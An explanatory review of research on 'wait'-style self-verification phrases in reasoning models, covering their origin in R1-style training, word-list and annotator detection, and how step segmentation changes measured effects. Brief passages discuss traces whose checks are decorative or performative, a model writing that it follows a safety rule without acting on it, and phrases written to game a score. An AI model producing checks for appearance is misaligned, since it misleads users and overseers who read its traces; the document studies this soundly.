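# Self-verification phrases in reasoning models: do they correct errors?

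## What self-verification phrases are, and what counts as correcting an error

A large language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and each token depends on the text before it. When given a sum, the model can answer immediately or write out some working first. This working is called its chain of thought, or trace for short. By 2022, researchers had found that a request as simple as "Let's think step by step" could prompt a model to write a trace, and that doing so improved its answers to hard questions.

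A reasoning model needs no such request, because its developer has trained it to write a trace, often several thousand tokens long, before it answers. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, calls these "internal reasoning tokens". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model on a simple maths problem. The ordinary model followed one approach to the end and never tested its result, while the reasoning model tried several approaches and kept going back over what it had already worked out.

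Self-verification phrases are words such as "wait", "hold on", "let me re-check" and "let me verify" that a reasoning model writes when it returns to an earlier step. They sound like a person noticing a mistake. Sometimes the model has made a mistake and corrects it, but often it has made none, or it has made one and fails to correct it.

### Where the phrases come from

With o1 in 2024, OpenAI first showed how much a model could achieve with long traces, but it published neither the traces nor the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model with readable traces and downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most research on self-verification phrases has been done since then.

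The method behind R1 is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe applying it to a base model, meaning one that has so far learned only to continue text. The result was an experimental model, R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran test cases where the answer was computer code, and gave a reward for a right answer and another for putting the working between the required tags. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

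A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

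This reward ignores the working itself. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a "wait" that led to a real repair and a "wait" that led nowhere get the same credit if both attempts end in the right answer. Training can favor useful checks only over many attempts, if those checks appear more often in the attempts that succeed.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. Guo and colleagues also noticed what they called an "aha moment". The model was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. It squared both sides twice and reached an equation of the fourth degree. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and then started again from the original equation.

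This passage made "wait" famous. The published excerpt breaks off while the model is squaring both sides for the second time, repeating steps it had already taken. The second pass doesn't overturn any wrong result in the excerpt. So the best-known example of a self-verification phrase shows that a model started over, but not whether starting over helped.

Guo and colleagues also counted ten "reflective" words, among them "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They interpreted this as the model learning a new form of reflection. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the late spike may come from the model having more room to write.

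Part of the excitement came from how badly earlier models had done at this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using that review, with no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but without the key it fell to 74.7%. The models could sometimes produce a better answer, but they could not tell which answers to leave alone. Because these 2023 models reviewed finished answers on request, the results do not settle how well a current reasoning model checks its work inside a trace.

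The phrases were already present before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, and found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its responses. One likely source is its training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen a good deal of reasoning.

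*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning from base models that did not use "wait", accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and "hmm" or "let me check" did not replace it. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage of training on selected text, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the finished base model then raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. Models mostly pick up the word from text, and later training may make it more frequent, but accuracy can improve greatly without it.

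The style of the released R1's reasoning was partly a design decision. DeepSeek's annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational, first-person style, a language model produced more like them, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the result. Guo and colleagues say they did this for user experience, and warn that such patterns may elicit "unwarranted trust".

### Phrase, recomputation and correction

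Announcing a check, doing the check, and correcting an error are different things, though they are easy to confuse. A self-verification phrase is only the wording that announces a check. Doing the check requires recomputation, which means deriving the result again in a way that could produce a different one. A correction changes a wrong result to a right one.

An invented example keeps them apart. A model has to multiply 17 by 24. The right answer is 408, since 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Here are four ways the trace might go:

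| Version | First result | What the model writes next | Recomputation in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 398 | "wait, let me re-check", then 340 + 68 = 408 | yes | wrong becomes right |
| (b) | 398 | "wait, let me re-check, yes, 398" | none | stays wrong |
| (c) | 408 | 340 + 68 = 408, so the result holds | yes | stays right |
| (d) | 408 | "yes, 408" | none | stays right |

Versions (a) and (b) open with the same words, but in (a) the model redoes the multiplication and corrects the error, while in (b) it does neither. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the model corrected an error.

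In both (c) and (d), the answer is 408 before and after the check, so recording only those two answers would not distinguish them. If the first result had been 398, working out 340 + 68 would have exposed the error, while a bare "yes" would have let it through. An unchanged answer therefore does not show whether the model computed anything during the check.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call a check "confirmatory" if the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and "corrective" if a wrong answer becomes right. By this definition, (b), (c) and (d) are all confirmatory. More than 90% of the checks they counted in eight reasoning models on mathematics were confirmatory, a figure that covers all three cases.

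Real traces are messier than the invented one. Marjanović and colleagues print R1's trace for a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model reaches 3 bolts, writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", halves 2 again and gets 3 again. It then checks whether "half that much" might refer to something else, concludes that it does not, considers half of the total, rejects that too, and answers 3. The trace repeats version (c) several times. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and think a moderate amount of it may be a useful check.

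Recomputation can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In another of their examples, R1 has to count the ways of seating 8 people at a round table when 3 of them want to sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. A second method gives it 240, many cycles of comparison follow, and a later attempt gives 480. The model was plainly deriving results that could differ from its first answer, but the new results were wrong.

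Models can also correct themselves without using the phrase. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the "Wait, wait" style. Searching for the word "wait" would have missed those corrections.

Some researchers use labels that capture part of this distinction. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, separates verification, in which the model systematically checks intermediate results, from backtracking, in which it identifies an error and revises its method. Backtracking in this sense does not require the revised result to be right, so a model that replaced 720 with 240 could qualify.

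Whether a check changed the answer and whether the model computed anything during the check are separate questions. Comparing the answers before and after the check settles the first and, if the right answer is known, shows whether a change was for the better. The second is harder. Written working is some evidence of computation, but a model might copy 340 + 68 from an earlier line without deriving anything, and it might also multiply two small numbers inside the network and write only "yes". Removing the check to see whether the answer changes doesn't settle the second question either. Zhao, Sun and colleagues point out that when the first derivation and the check are each sufficient for the answer, disturbing one may change nothing because the other still produces it.

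### Why it matters, and whose traces researchers can read

Checks cost money because they use tokens. In the models that Kang and colleagues studied, the text after the first complete answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model. Users pay for this text even when they cannot read it. According to *adaptive thinking*, a page of documentation for Claude models, Anthropic charges for the full thinking tokens, not the summary that the user receives.

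A person who reads "let me verify" will probably trust the number that follows more, and in version (b) that trust is misplaced. The same problem affects people who oversee a model by reading its traces for signs that it is about to do something harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that many steps in a trace are decorative, meaning that altering them barely changes the answer. They ask whether a model could write that it will follow a safety rule without that sentence affecting what it does.

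Outside researchers need the raw trace to study any of this, and for the leading commercial models they mostly cannot get it. Anthropic states that Claude users see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that, for safety, users see the reasoning of models like o3 and o4-mini only in summarised form. Summaries are poor material for this subject because they can drop a "wait" that the model wrote, or shrink a page of recomputation to a remark that the result was checked.

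Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model and keep every token it generates. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how programmers can pass on the raw trace from gpt-oss, its open-weight family, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts itself do not offer this for now. Researchers still often study DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its traces. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues also sampled OLMo-3, Xiaomi's MiMo, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models. Most of the evidence on self-verification phrases comes from models like these working on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, and it may not carry over to Claude or to OpenAI's hosted models.

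## Finding the checks, and seeing whether any work was written down

Researchers have to find a check before they can tell whether it corrected anything. Reading every trace is rarely practical. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted keywords in sets of 40,000 responses. Some researchers search for words on a list. Others have a second language model, the annotator, label each trace by following written instructions. Some use a list and then compare its labels with an annotator's, as *ReflCtrl* (2025) does for paragraphs containing phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check".

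### Word lists

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts a response as self-reflective if it contains any term from a typical list of 17, including "wait", "recheck", "try again" and "reconsider". In outputs from DeepSeek-R1, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the detections, so the result depends almost entirely on how R1 uses that word.

Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their list because both often gave false alarms. They kept 15 terms they considered safer, such as "double-check" and "go over the steps". The two lists could give very different counts on the same R1 outputs.

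A list of phrases that suits one model may also fail on another. Liu and colleagues often found "re-evaluate" and "re-examine" in responses from the Qwen2.5 family but never in those from the DeepSeek family, while Llama models favored "think again". Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which was trained on reasoning traces, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps". It wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, while most models with similar training wrote it several times.

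Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, build separate word lists for each model and keep words of hesitation, such as "maybe", apart from words of testing, such as "verify". They started by asking four language models, five times each, for 50 words that a speaker uses when unsure and 50 that a speaker uses when testing an answer already given. They kept a word if at least three of the four models included it in at least three of their five lists.

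They then used an embedding model, which turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. They dropped words whose numbers were far from the rest of their group and kept the ten most central words of each kind. The hesitation words included "possibly", "maybe" and "perhaps". The testing words included "check", "recheck" and "verifying", but also "reassess" and "reevaluate", although the request was for words of active testing, "not merely reconsidering or reflecting".

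To adapt the lists to a particular model, Pandey and colleagues took 90 of its traces and collected every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. They scored each phrase g by

Δ(g) = cos(g, c_verify) − cos(g, c_hedge)

where cos measures how similar two embeddings are, and c_verify and c_hedge are the averages of the two groups of starting words. Phrases with a clearly positive score joined the testing list, phrases with a clearly negative one joined the hesitation list, and the rest dropped out. Nobody had to label a trace or know the right answers.

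The measure they compute from the lists is the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

Here h is the number of hesitation phrases in a trace and v is the number of testing phrases. A trace with six hesitations and two testing phrases scores 6/3 = 2, and one with six hesitations and no testing phrases scores 6. A high ratio is meant to indicate unresolved doubt in the trace.

Pandey and colleagues tried this on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher ratio about 75% of the time. Trace length identified the wrong answer 70% of the time, and the confidence the model stated when asked did about as well as the ratio. Adding the ratio and the stated confidence together raised this to 79%. The most accurate traces were the 1,384 of 5,455 with no hesitation phrase, of which 96.1% ended in the right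 answer, compared with roughly 80% overall.

This last result is little evidence about checking, however, because the ratio is zero whenever h is zero, whatever v is. The result reflects an absence of hesitation, and easy questions may produce less hesitation. The ratio predicts whether the final answer is right, but it does not show whether any particular "let me verify" led to a test. Pandey and colleagues warn that a model could distort the score by writing such phrases without checking anything. Their published lists also omit "wait", as Kou and colleagues point out. Only summaries of the traces were available for three of the seven models. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced only seven traces without hesitation, four of them with right answers.

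### What a list gets wrong

The simplest false alarm is a "wait" that opens a new idea. In the invented sentence "Wait, maybe there's a quicker way using symmetry," the model changes its approach without testing anything. Other false alarms only restate something, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which Kou and colleagues found in a solution by OLMo-3 that contained "wait" 36 times.

Even a carefully chosen term can mislead. Liu and colleagues print a response to a question asking which multiple of 23 is 4 more than a multiple of 89. In the response, the model plans to try values of k in turn and, if one fails, "increase k and check again". That phrase matches the list, but the model has not yet carried out the search it describes.

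Lists also miss real checks. The recomputation in version (c) of the multiplication example above contains none of the 17 terms on the first list or the 15 on Liu and colleagues' list.

### Annotators

An annotator can recognise version (c) by reading the whole passage. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find reflection that contains no keyword, but it also made mistakes. In one response, the model was looking for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. It tried 496, found that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labelled this as self-reflection, whereas Liu and colleagues regard it as ordinary solving. They combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's false alarms, but if both have to agree, checks without keywords are missed again.

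Two studies can report different amounts of checking for the same traces, because the count depends on the annotator's instructions as much as on the annotator. Liu and colleagues told their annotator to count "considering alternative approaches", which includes changes of strategy. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a step counts only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. Read strictly, this rule could exclude version (c), which mentions only numbers. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) defines verification as testing a result that the model has already computed, and has separate labels for abandoning an approach and for restating an earlier result. Version (c) meets this definition, and the rejection of 496 may too.

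An annotator's reliability depends on how fine a judgment it has to make. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models to skip their thinking and sorted the responses by whether the model had done so. GPT-4.1 labeled the responses first, and people corrected the unclear cases. On one model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, the final labels matched those of independent human annotators 98.2% of the time.

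Kou and colleagues set a harder task, deciding whether a single sentence revises something. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. (The 98.2% above corresponds to roughly 0.94, if the human annotators sorted the responses in about the same proportions.) A panel of ten people with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences by OLMo-3, some from before reinforcement learning and some from late in it. One annotator model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a kappa of 0.64 against the panel and another, gpt-oss-20b, reached 0.71. A simple rule that looked for replaced values and explicit negations reached only 0.3.

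Qwen2.5-7B's labels reversed the trend in revisions over training, despite a kappa of 0.64. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the panel's labels but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by Qwen2.5-7B's, because it labeled too many early sentences as revisions. The sample was small, and the panel's later figure could plausibly lie between 4.4% and 36.0%. Still, anyone comparing two models with an annotator needs human labels for both, because annotation errors concentrated in one model's output can create or reverse a difference.

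### Judging whether the text holds a recomputation

Once a list or an annotator has flagged a passage, a reader can judge it by asking what claim it tests, what work it contains, and whether that work could have given a different result.

A phrase counts as a check only if the claim being checked is already in the trace. Zhu and colleagues show a response about a choir that sings one song of 150 seconds twice and another of 240 seconds once. After listing the songs, the model writes "Wait, let me check the total sum. 300 + 240 = 540." and then confirms that the calculation is correct. Despite the wording, the model was adding the numbers for the first time, because no total had appeared earlier in the trace.

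Next, the passage has to show the model redoing the work or reaching the result by another route. *ReJump* (2025) has a strict rule for redoing. It breaks a solution into sub-problems, and the annotator may record that the model reworked one of them only if the model solves it again in the text, rather than just using its result. In the example given to the annotator, a model finds the side of a triangle with corners at the origin, (x, y) and (−x, y). It then says it will verify the distances, and puts its values for x and y into √(x² + y²) and 2x, two formulas it had derived earlier. Under the rule, this counts as a general check against the problem, because the model did not derive the formulas again.

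*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists other ways for a verifier to check an answer: rebuilding the equation from the problem, checking the answer's unit and size, confirming that each condition has been used, and substituting the answer back. These checks catch different errors. For example, if a model forgets a coupon when working out a bill, adding up the same prices again gives the same wrong total, but going through the conditions one by one should reveal the omission.

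A passage's value as a check depends on which errors it could have exposed. In the triangle example, the check could expose a slip in solving for x, because the slip would probably make the two lengths unequal. The check would miss a mistake in one of the formulas, because the model used that formula both to find x and to check it.

### Checks written on request

Some researchers have measured how often a model that announces a check goes on to do one. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, scored headings that announced a check separately from the checking itself. Five sizes of a non-reasoning model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each evaluated three flawed reports. One report claimed high user satisfaction based on a survey answered by 0.32% of users, most of them daily users.

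Under the baseline prompt, the model only had to give a conclusion. A second prompt set out seven steps, including making a prediction, verifying key results independently and stating the limits of the conclusion. A third added rules for missing information, and under a fourth the model only had to declare whether it had enough information. Two AI raters recorded whether each response had a section for predictions or limits and, separately, whether the model carried out a substantive test, such as a sensitivity analysis or a counterfactual calculation. The table shows the results for the four larger models after Yin resolved the raters' disagreements.

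| Prompt | Has a predictions or limits section | Carries out a test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven steps | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven steps, with rules for missing information | 60 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Declare whether information is sufficient | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Every response to the seven-step prompt included the sections, but these responses contained no more tests than the baseline. The second column is less certain than the first because, for the seven-step prompt, one rater had found tests in six responses and the other in only one. All seven tests in the table came from the survey task, one of only three tasks, so the rates may not hold for other tasks.

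A response could count as containing a test even if the test was not useful. In one that counted, the model assumed a standard deviation and calculated an interval for average satisfaction. It got the width slightly wrong, and even a correct interval would not have addressed the real problem, which was who had answered the survey. In another response, about a report on successful startups, the model pointed out that 3% of the founders lacked the experience the report called necessary, and asked for data on startups that had failed. This was a better criticism, but it did not count as a test.

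Huang (2026), in *ReFlect*, studied longer tasks, from software repair to competition mathematics. Two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, had to fill in a checklist every three steps on the state of the work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction and the next decision. In an audit of 100 of Qwen's checklists, 90 were boilerplate (95% confidence interval 82.6% to 94.5%), with entries such as "No contradictions with earlier steps." Only eight identified a genuine issue or led to a change of course. The share that did so was highest in competition mathematics, at 25% of 20 checklists, and zero in three of the six kinds of task.

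The checklists changed the answer in 1 of 60 runs with Qwen (95% interval 0.3% to 8.9%) and 0 of 60 with Llama (0% to 6.0%). The single change replaced one wrong answer with another, so none of the 120 runs contained a corrective check. The intervals are wide because the samples are small. For zero events in n runs, the upper limit of the interval that Huang uses is z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96, which for 60 runs gives 3.84 / 63.84, or 6.0%. A simpler explanation for Llama's zero is that it did not write a proper checklist in 85% of its runs, so there was often no check that could have succeeded or failed.

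These prompted checks differ from the ones a reasoning model starts itself. Huang's models had to reflect at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and Yin's followed a template. A reasoning model writes "wait" where its training has made the word likely, which may or may not be where it has made an error. The rates from these two studies therefore cannot be used as estimates for reasoning models.

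### Work that the text cannot reveal

Even when a model writes out a complete recomputation, it may be fitting the work to an answer it had already reached. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines 1,704 steps, from 314 responses, that models wrote after settling on an answer. The leading answer never changed during these steps, and its probability moved by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of them. The study argues that real verification would have led to at least one revision. This evidence is suggestive, but a sound check of a right answer would also leave it unchanged.

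A model may also do a real check without writing it down. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which banning words such as "wait" barely reduced the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models may have kept checking, either with different words or without writing anything, or the checks that usually followed the banned words may have contributed little.

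## How the size of a step changes the measurement

To measure how much a check contributed to the answer, most methods cut the trace into steps and score each one. The model writes one continuous run of tokens, so researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends, and their choice affects the scores. A check that corrected an error can look almost useless if a study scores its sentences one at a time, while scoring a phrase that checks nothing together with the work around it can make the phrase look important.

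### Where studies cut the trace

*TRACES* (2026), which tags steps to stop a model's reasoning early, reviews how earlier work divided reasoning into steps and finds no agreement on what a step is. The smallest possible unit is the token. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, argue against using tokens as steps because a token rarely holds a complete piece of reasoning and token boundaries depend on trivial details. For example, "but" can become a different token when it is capitalized or preceded by a space.

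Several studies treat each sentence as a step. Zhao and colleagues, in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), score how much the answer depends on each sentence and count a sentence as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. Kou and colleagues' panel also labelled single sentences. Other researchers treat each line as a step. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) required models to put each step on its own line.

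The most common boundary between steps is a blank line, which reasoning models often leave between paragraphs. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this boundary. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the practice by citing PRM800K, a large collection of solutions that people annotated step by step. Line breaks separate the steps in that collection, and they often coincide with a move to a new subgoal. But the paper concedes that researchers have done little to validate any way of dividing reasoning into steps.

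Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, split traces into steps so that a panel of models can identify the step that contains a mistake. They warn that a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, and that some models rarely use blank lines. They split a trace only where a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before the blank line.

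The rule for dividing text into steps can determine whether a checking phrase and its calculation count as one step. Suppose a model writes "Let me re-check:", leaves a blank line, and then writes "340 + 68 = 408." A rule that splits at every blank line puts the phrase and the calculation in separate steps. A stricter rule that splits at a blank line only after the end of a sentence keeps them together, because a colon does not end a sentence. If the model had put a full stop after "re-check", both rules would separate them.

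Units larger than a step can start at the self-verification phrase itself. *When2Think* (2026) describes grouping steps into "thoughts", with a new thought starting at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". This keeps the phrase with the work that follows it. But each thought continues until the next such word, so it may also include ordinary solving unrelated to the check. This method also splits a check containing three "waits" into three thoughts.

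Kang and colleagues, whose counts of confirmatory checks appeared earlier, compare each candidate answer with the next. A candidate answer is an answer to the whole question that the model writes before its final one. They treat all the text between two consecutive candidates as a single block, however long it is.

Some researchers use a language model to split traces into chunks. *StepWiser* (2025) gives the model rules, including that each chunk should serve one purpose and that a new chunk should begin when the text moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. These rules suit the study of checks better than splitting at blank lines does. Wang and colleagues object that a language model may split the same trace differently each time and may also change the wording. Changed wording is a serious problem in a causal test, where researchers feed the text back to the model they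 are studying. For a test that removes single sentences, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split the text and instructed it to preserve all the original formatting.

He and Li instead ask the model under study to write a heading above each step. Qwen3-1.7B did this in 1,020 of 1,024 responses, but Gemma-4-E2B-it did in only 772. When a response lacks these headings, He and Li look for others, such as "Analysis" or "Conclusion", and if there are none they treat the remaining text as one step. The headings barely affected Qwen's average accuracy (43.8% with them, 43.4% without). But the method is of limited use for studying spontaneous checks, because asking for numbered steps may change when and how a model checks itself.

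Limiting the number of steps also affects the measurement, because it makes steps longer in long traces. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) allows at most 100 steps per trace, to limit computation, and merges neighbouring steps in traces that exceed this. A trace of 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, and a trace of 1,000 steps becomes 100 groups of ten. If a study with such a limit finds fewer decorative steps in long traces, the reason may be that the steps are longer.

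*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* divides each trace into at most eight units and puts any remaining text in the last one. A check near the end of a long trace therefore shares a unit with whatever else the model wrote there. How a trace is divided can also affect whether it is included in a study, because the paper left out any problem whose solution had fewer than two recognisable steps. This removed no problems for one combination of model and test set, but 185 of 1,319 (14%) for another.

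### One check, four cuts

The multiplication example from earlier shows how much the size of a step can matter. A model multiplies 17 by 24 and first gets 398. It then writes a six-sentence check and arrives at 408, its final answer. A researcher can track this with early answering, which means stopping the trace after each sentence, making the model answer at once, and recording the probability it gives to 408. The numbers are invented.

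| Sentence | Probability of 408 afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (before the check) | 0.200 | |
| Wait, let me re-check that. | 0.200 | 0 |
| The question asks for 17 × 24. | 0.202 | 0.002 |
| 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| 340 + 68 = 408. | 0.945 | 0.740 |
| So 398 was wrong. | 0.948 | 0.003 |
| The product is 408. | 0.950 | 0.002 |

Suppose the researcher calls a step inert if it changes the probability by 0.005 or less. (Zhao and colleagues use the same threshold for a different score.) The share of inert steps then depends on how many sentences go into a step:

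| Cut | Steps | Inert steps | Share inert | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 6 | 5 | 83% | 0.75 |
| Pairs of sentences | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.75 |
| Groups of three | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Whole check | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.75 |

The check corrected the error, but it would be accurate to report either that 83% of the steps were inert or that none were, depending on the step size.

The total stays the same for a simple reason. If p_k is the probability after step k, and the check has n steps, then

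(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_n − p_(n−1)) = p_n − p_0

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. He and Li prove the same thing for the expected reward from a piece of reasoning. However the reasoning is divided, the credits of its parts add up to the expected reward at the end minus the expected reward at the beginning. But the number of parts and the credit each receives depend on the division, and so does the share of inert steps, because it is calculated by counting parts.

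Larger steps usually make the share of inert steps smaller, but they can also make it larger. For example, a model's probability of giving the right answer might start at 0.95, fall to 0.55 after it writes "wait, maybe I dropped a carry", and return to 0.95 after it reworks the sum. Scoring each sentence separately shows a large fall and a large rise, but scoring the whole check as one block shows no effect. Kang and colleagues would count this check as confirmatory.

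A check's effect can also be spread over so many sentences that none of them reaches the threshold. Zhao and colleagues call a whole check decorative if every sentence in it scores below 0.005. If we applied that rule to changes in probability, a check of 20 sentences that each added 0.004 to the probability would count as decorative, although together they added 0.08.

Even the large change at "340 + 68 = 408" can mislead, because early answering credits the sentence at which the answer becomes available, and the work that made this possible may have come earlier. The previous sentence supplied both numbers but receives only 0.003. The opening phrase receives nothing, although the model might not have gone back over the multiplication without it.

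### Small effects need many samples

Small steps are also harder to measure when researchers estimate their effect by sampling. He and Li do this by letting a model continue many times from the point before a step and many times from the point after it, and then comparing how often the continuations end in the right answer. They show that the following number of continuations from each point is enough to tell whether an effect is positive or negative, with a chance of error of at most α:

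N ≥ (2 / Δ²) × ln(2 / α)

Here Δ is the size of the effect. For the whole check in the example, Δ is 0.75, and 14 continuations from each point are enough for a 5% chance of error. For a sentence with an effect of 0.003, the same formula gives about 820,000 continuations from each point. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but generating anything close to this many for every sentence in a long trace is not feasible. If an effect is spread evenly over m small units, each unit needs about m² times as many continuations as the whole.

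He and Li used 128 continuations from each point to evaluate 30,000 steps written by Qwen3-1.7B. At that sample size, the standard error of a single difference can be as high as 0.06, and the smallest nonzero difference is 1/128, or about 0.008. A threshold of 0.005 would therefore select only steps with an estimated difference of exactly zero. In successful solutions, 15.9% of steps had an estimate of zero, and sampling error alone could account for many of them. Averages over thousands of steps are much more reliable than the estimate for any one step.

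Researchers avoid sampling error when they read the probability of an answer directly from the model, as Zhao and colleagues do. They can measure changes far below 0.005, but they still have to decide how small a change is negligible.

### Work done twice, and work done elsewhere

Deletion tests also run into the problem of duplicate work mentioned earlier, which can arise inside a single check. Suppose the model computes 340 + 68 = 408 and then confirms it by another route, 240 + 168 = 408. Only when both calculations are gone does the model fall back on 398:

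| Deleted | Probability of 408 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 240 + 168 = 408 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The losses from deleting each calculation separately add up to 0, while the loss from deleting both is 0.75. Changes between successive early answers add up to the total change, but losses from separate deletions need not. Early answering would also attribute the whole rise to whichever calculation came first and nothing to the other.

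*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its deletion test. Deleting larger steps solves the problem only if both calculations fall inside the same step, so it does not help when one is in the original solution and the other is in the check. The score that Zhao and colleagues use includes a second test meant for such cases.

If a step is too large, a self-verification phrase can get credit for a correction it had nothing to do with. Suppose a step runs from one candidate answer, 398, to the next, 408. In it the model writes "Wait, let me re-check. Yes, 398." It then tries a new approach, computing 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracting 17 to get 408, which is correct. The check only repeated the wrong answer, and the correction came from the new approach, which had no self-verification phrase attached. But anyone who labels the step by its opening words will record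 a successful "wait".

Splitting the text into sentences avoids this error, but it often makes "Wait, let me re-check" a step on its own. That sentence contains no numbers or claims, so deleting it will seldom change an answer that the model derives from the rest of the text. A study will therefore count more inert steps when a model writes more of these sentences, even if a sound recomputation follows each one.

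### Labels for sentences and for paragraphs

Chen and colleagues compared two step sizes on the same traces, but only for their effect on how steps are labelled. They sorted the steps into 17 kinds of mental process in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. Their main collection holds 277,534 paragraphs of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. People labelled 9,841 of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest using instructions that Chen and colleagues had refined by comparing its labels with human ones.

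Agreement between the model and the human annotators was high overall, with a kappa of 0.81, but only 0.59 when every category counted equally. The rare kinds of reflection were among the categories with low agreement. The annotators started from the model's labels and corrected them where necessary, which probably raised the agreement.

Across the whole collection, 82.2% of paragraphs held exactly one kind of process, about 16% held two, and about 2% held more. Chen and colleagues then took 100 random traces and cut them into sentences as well:

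| Measure, for the same 100 traces | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Units per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |
| Units with a single kind of process | 73.2% | 89.0% |

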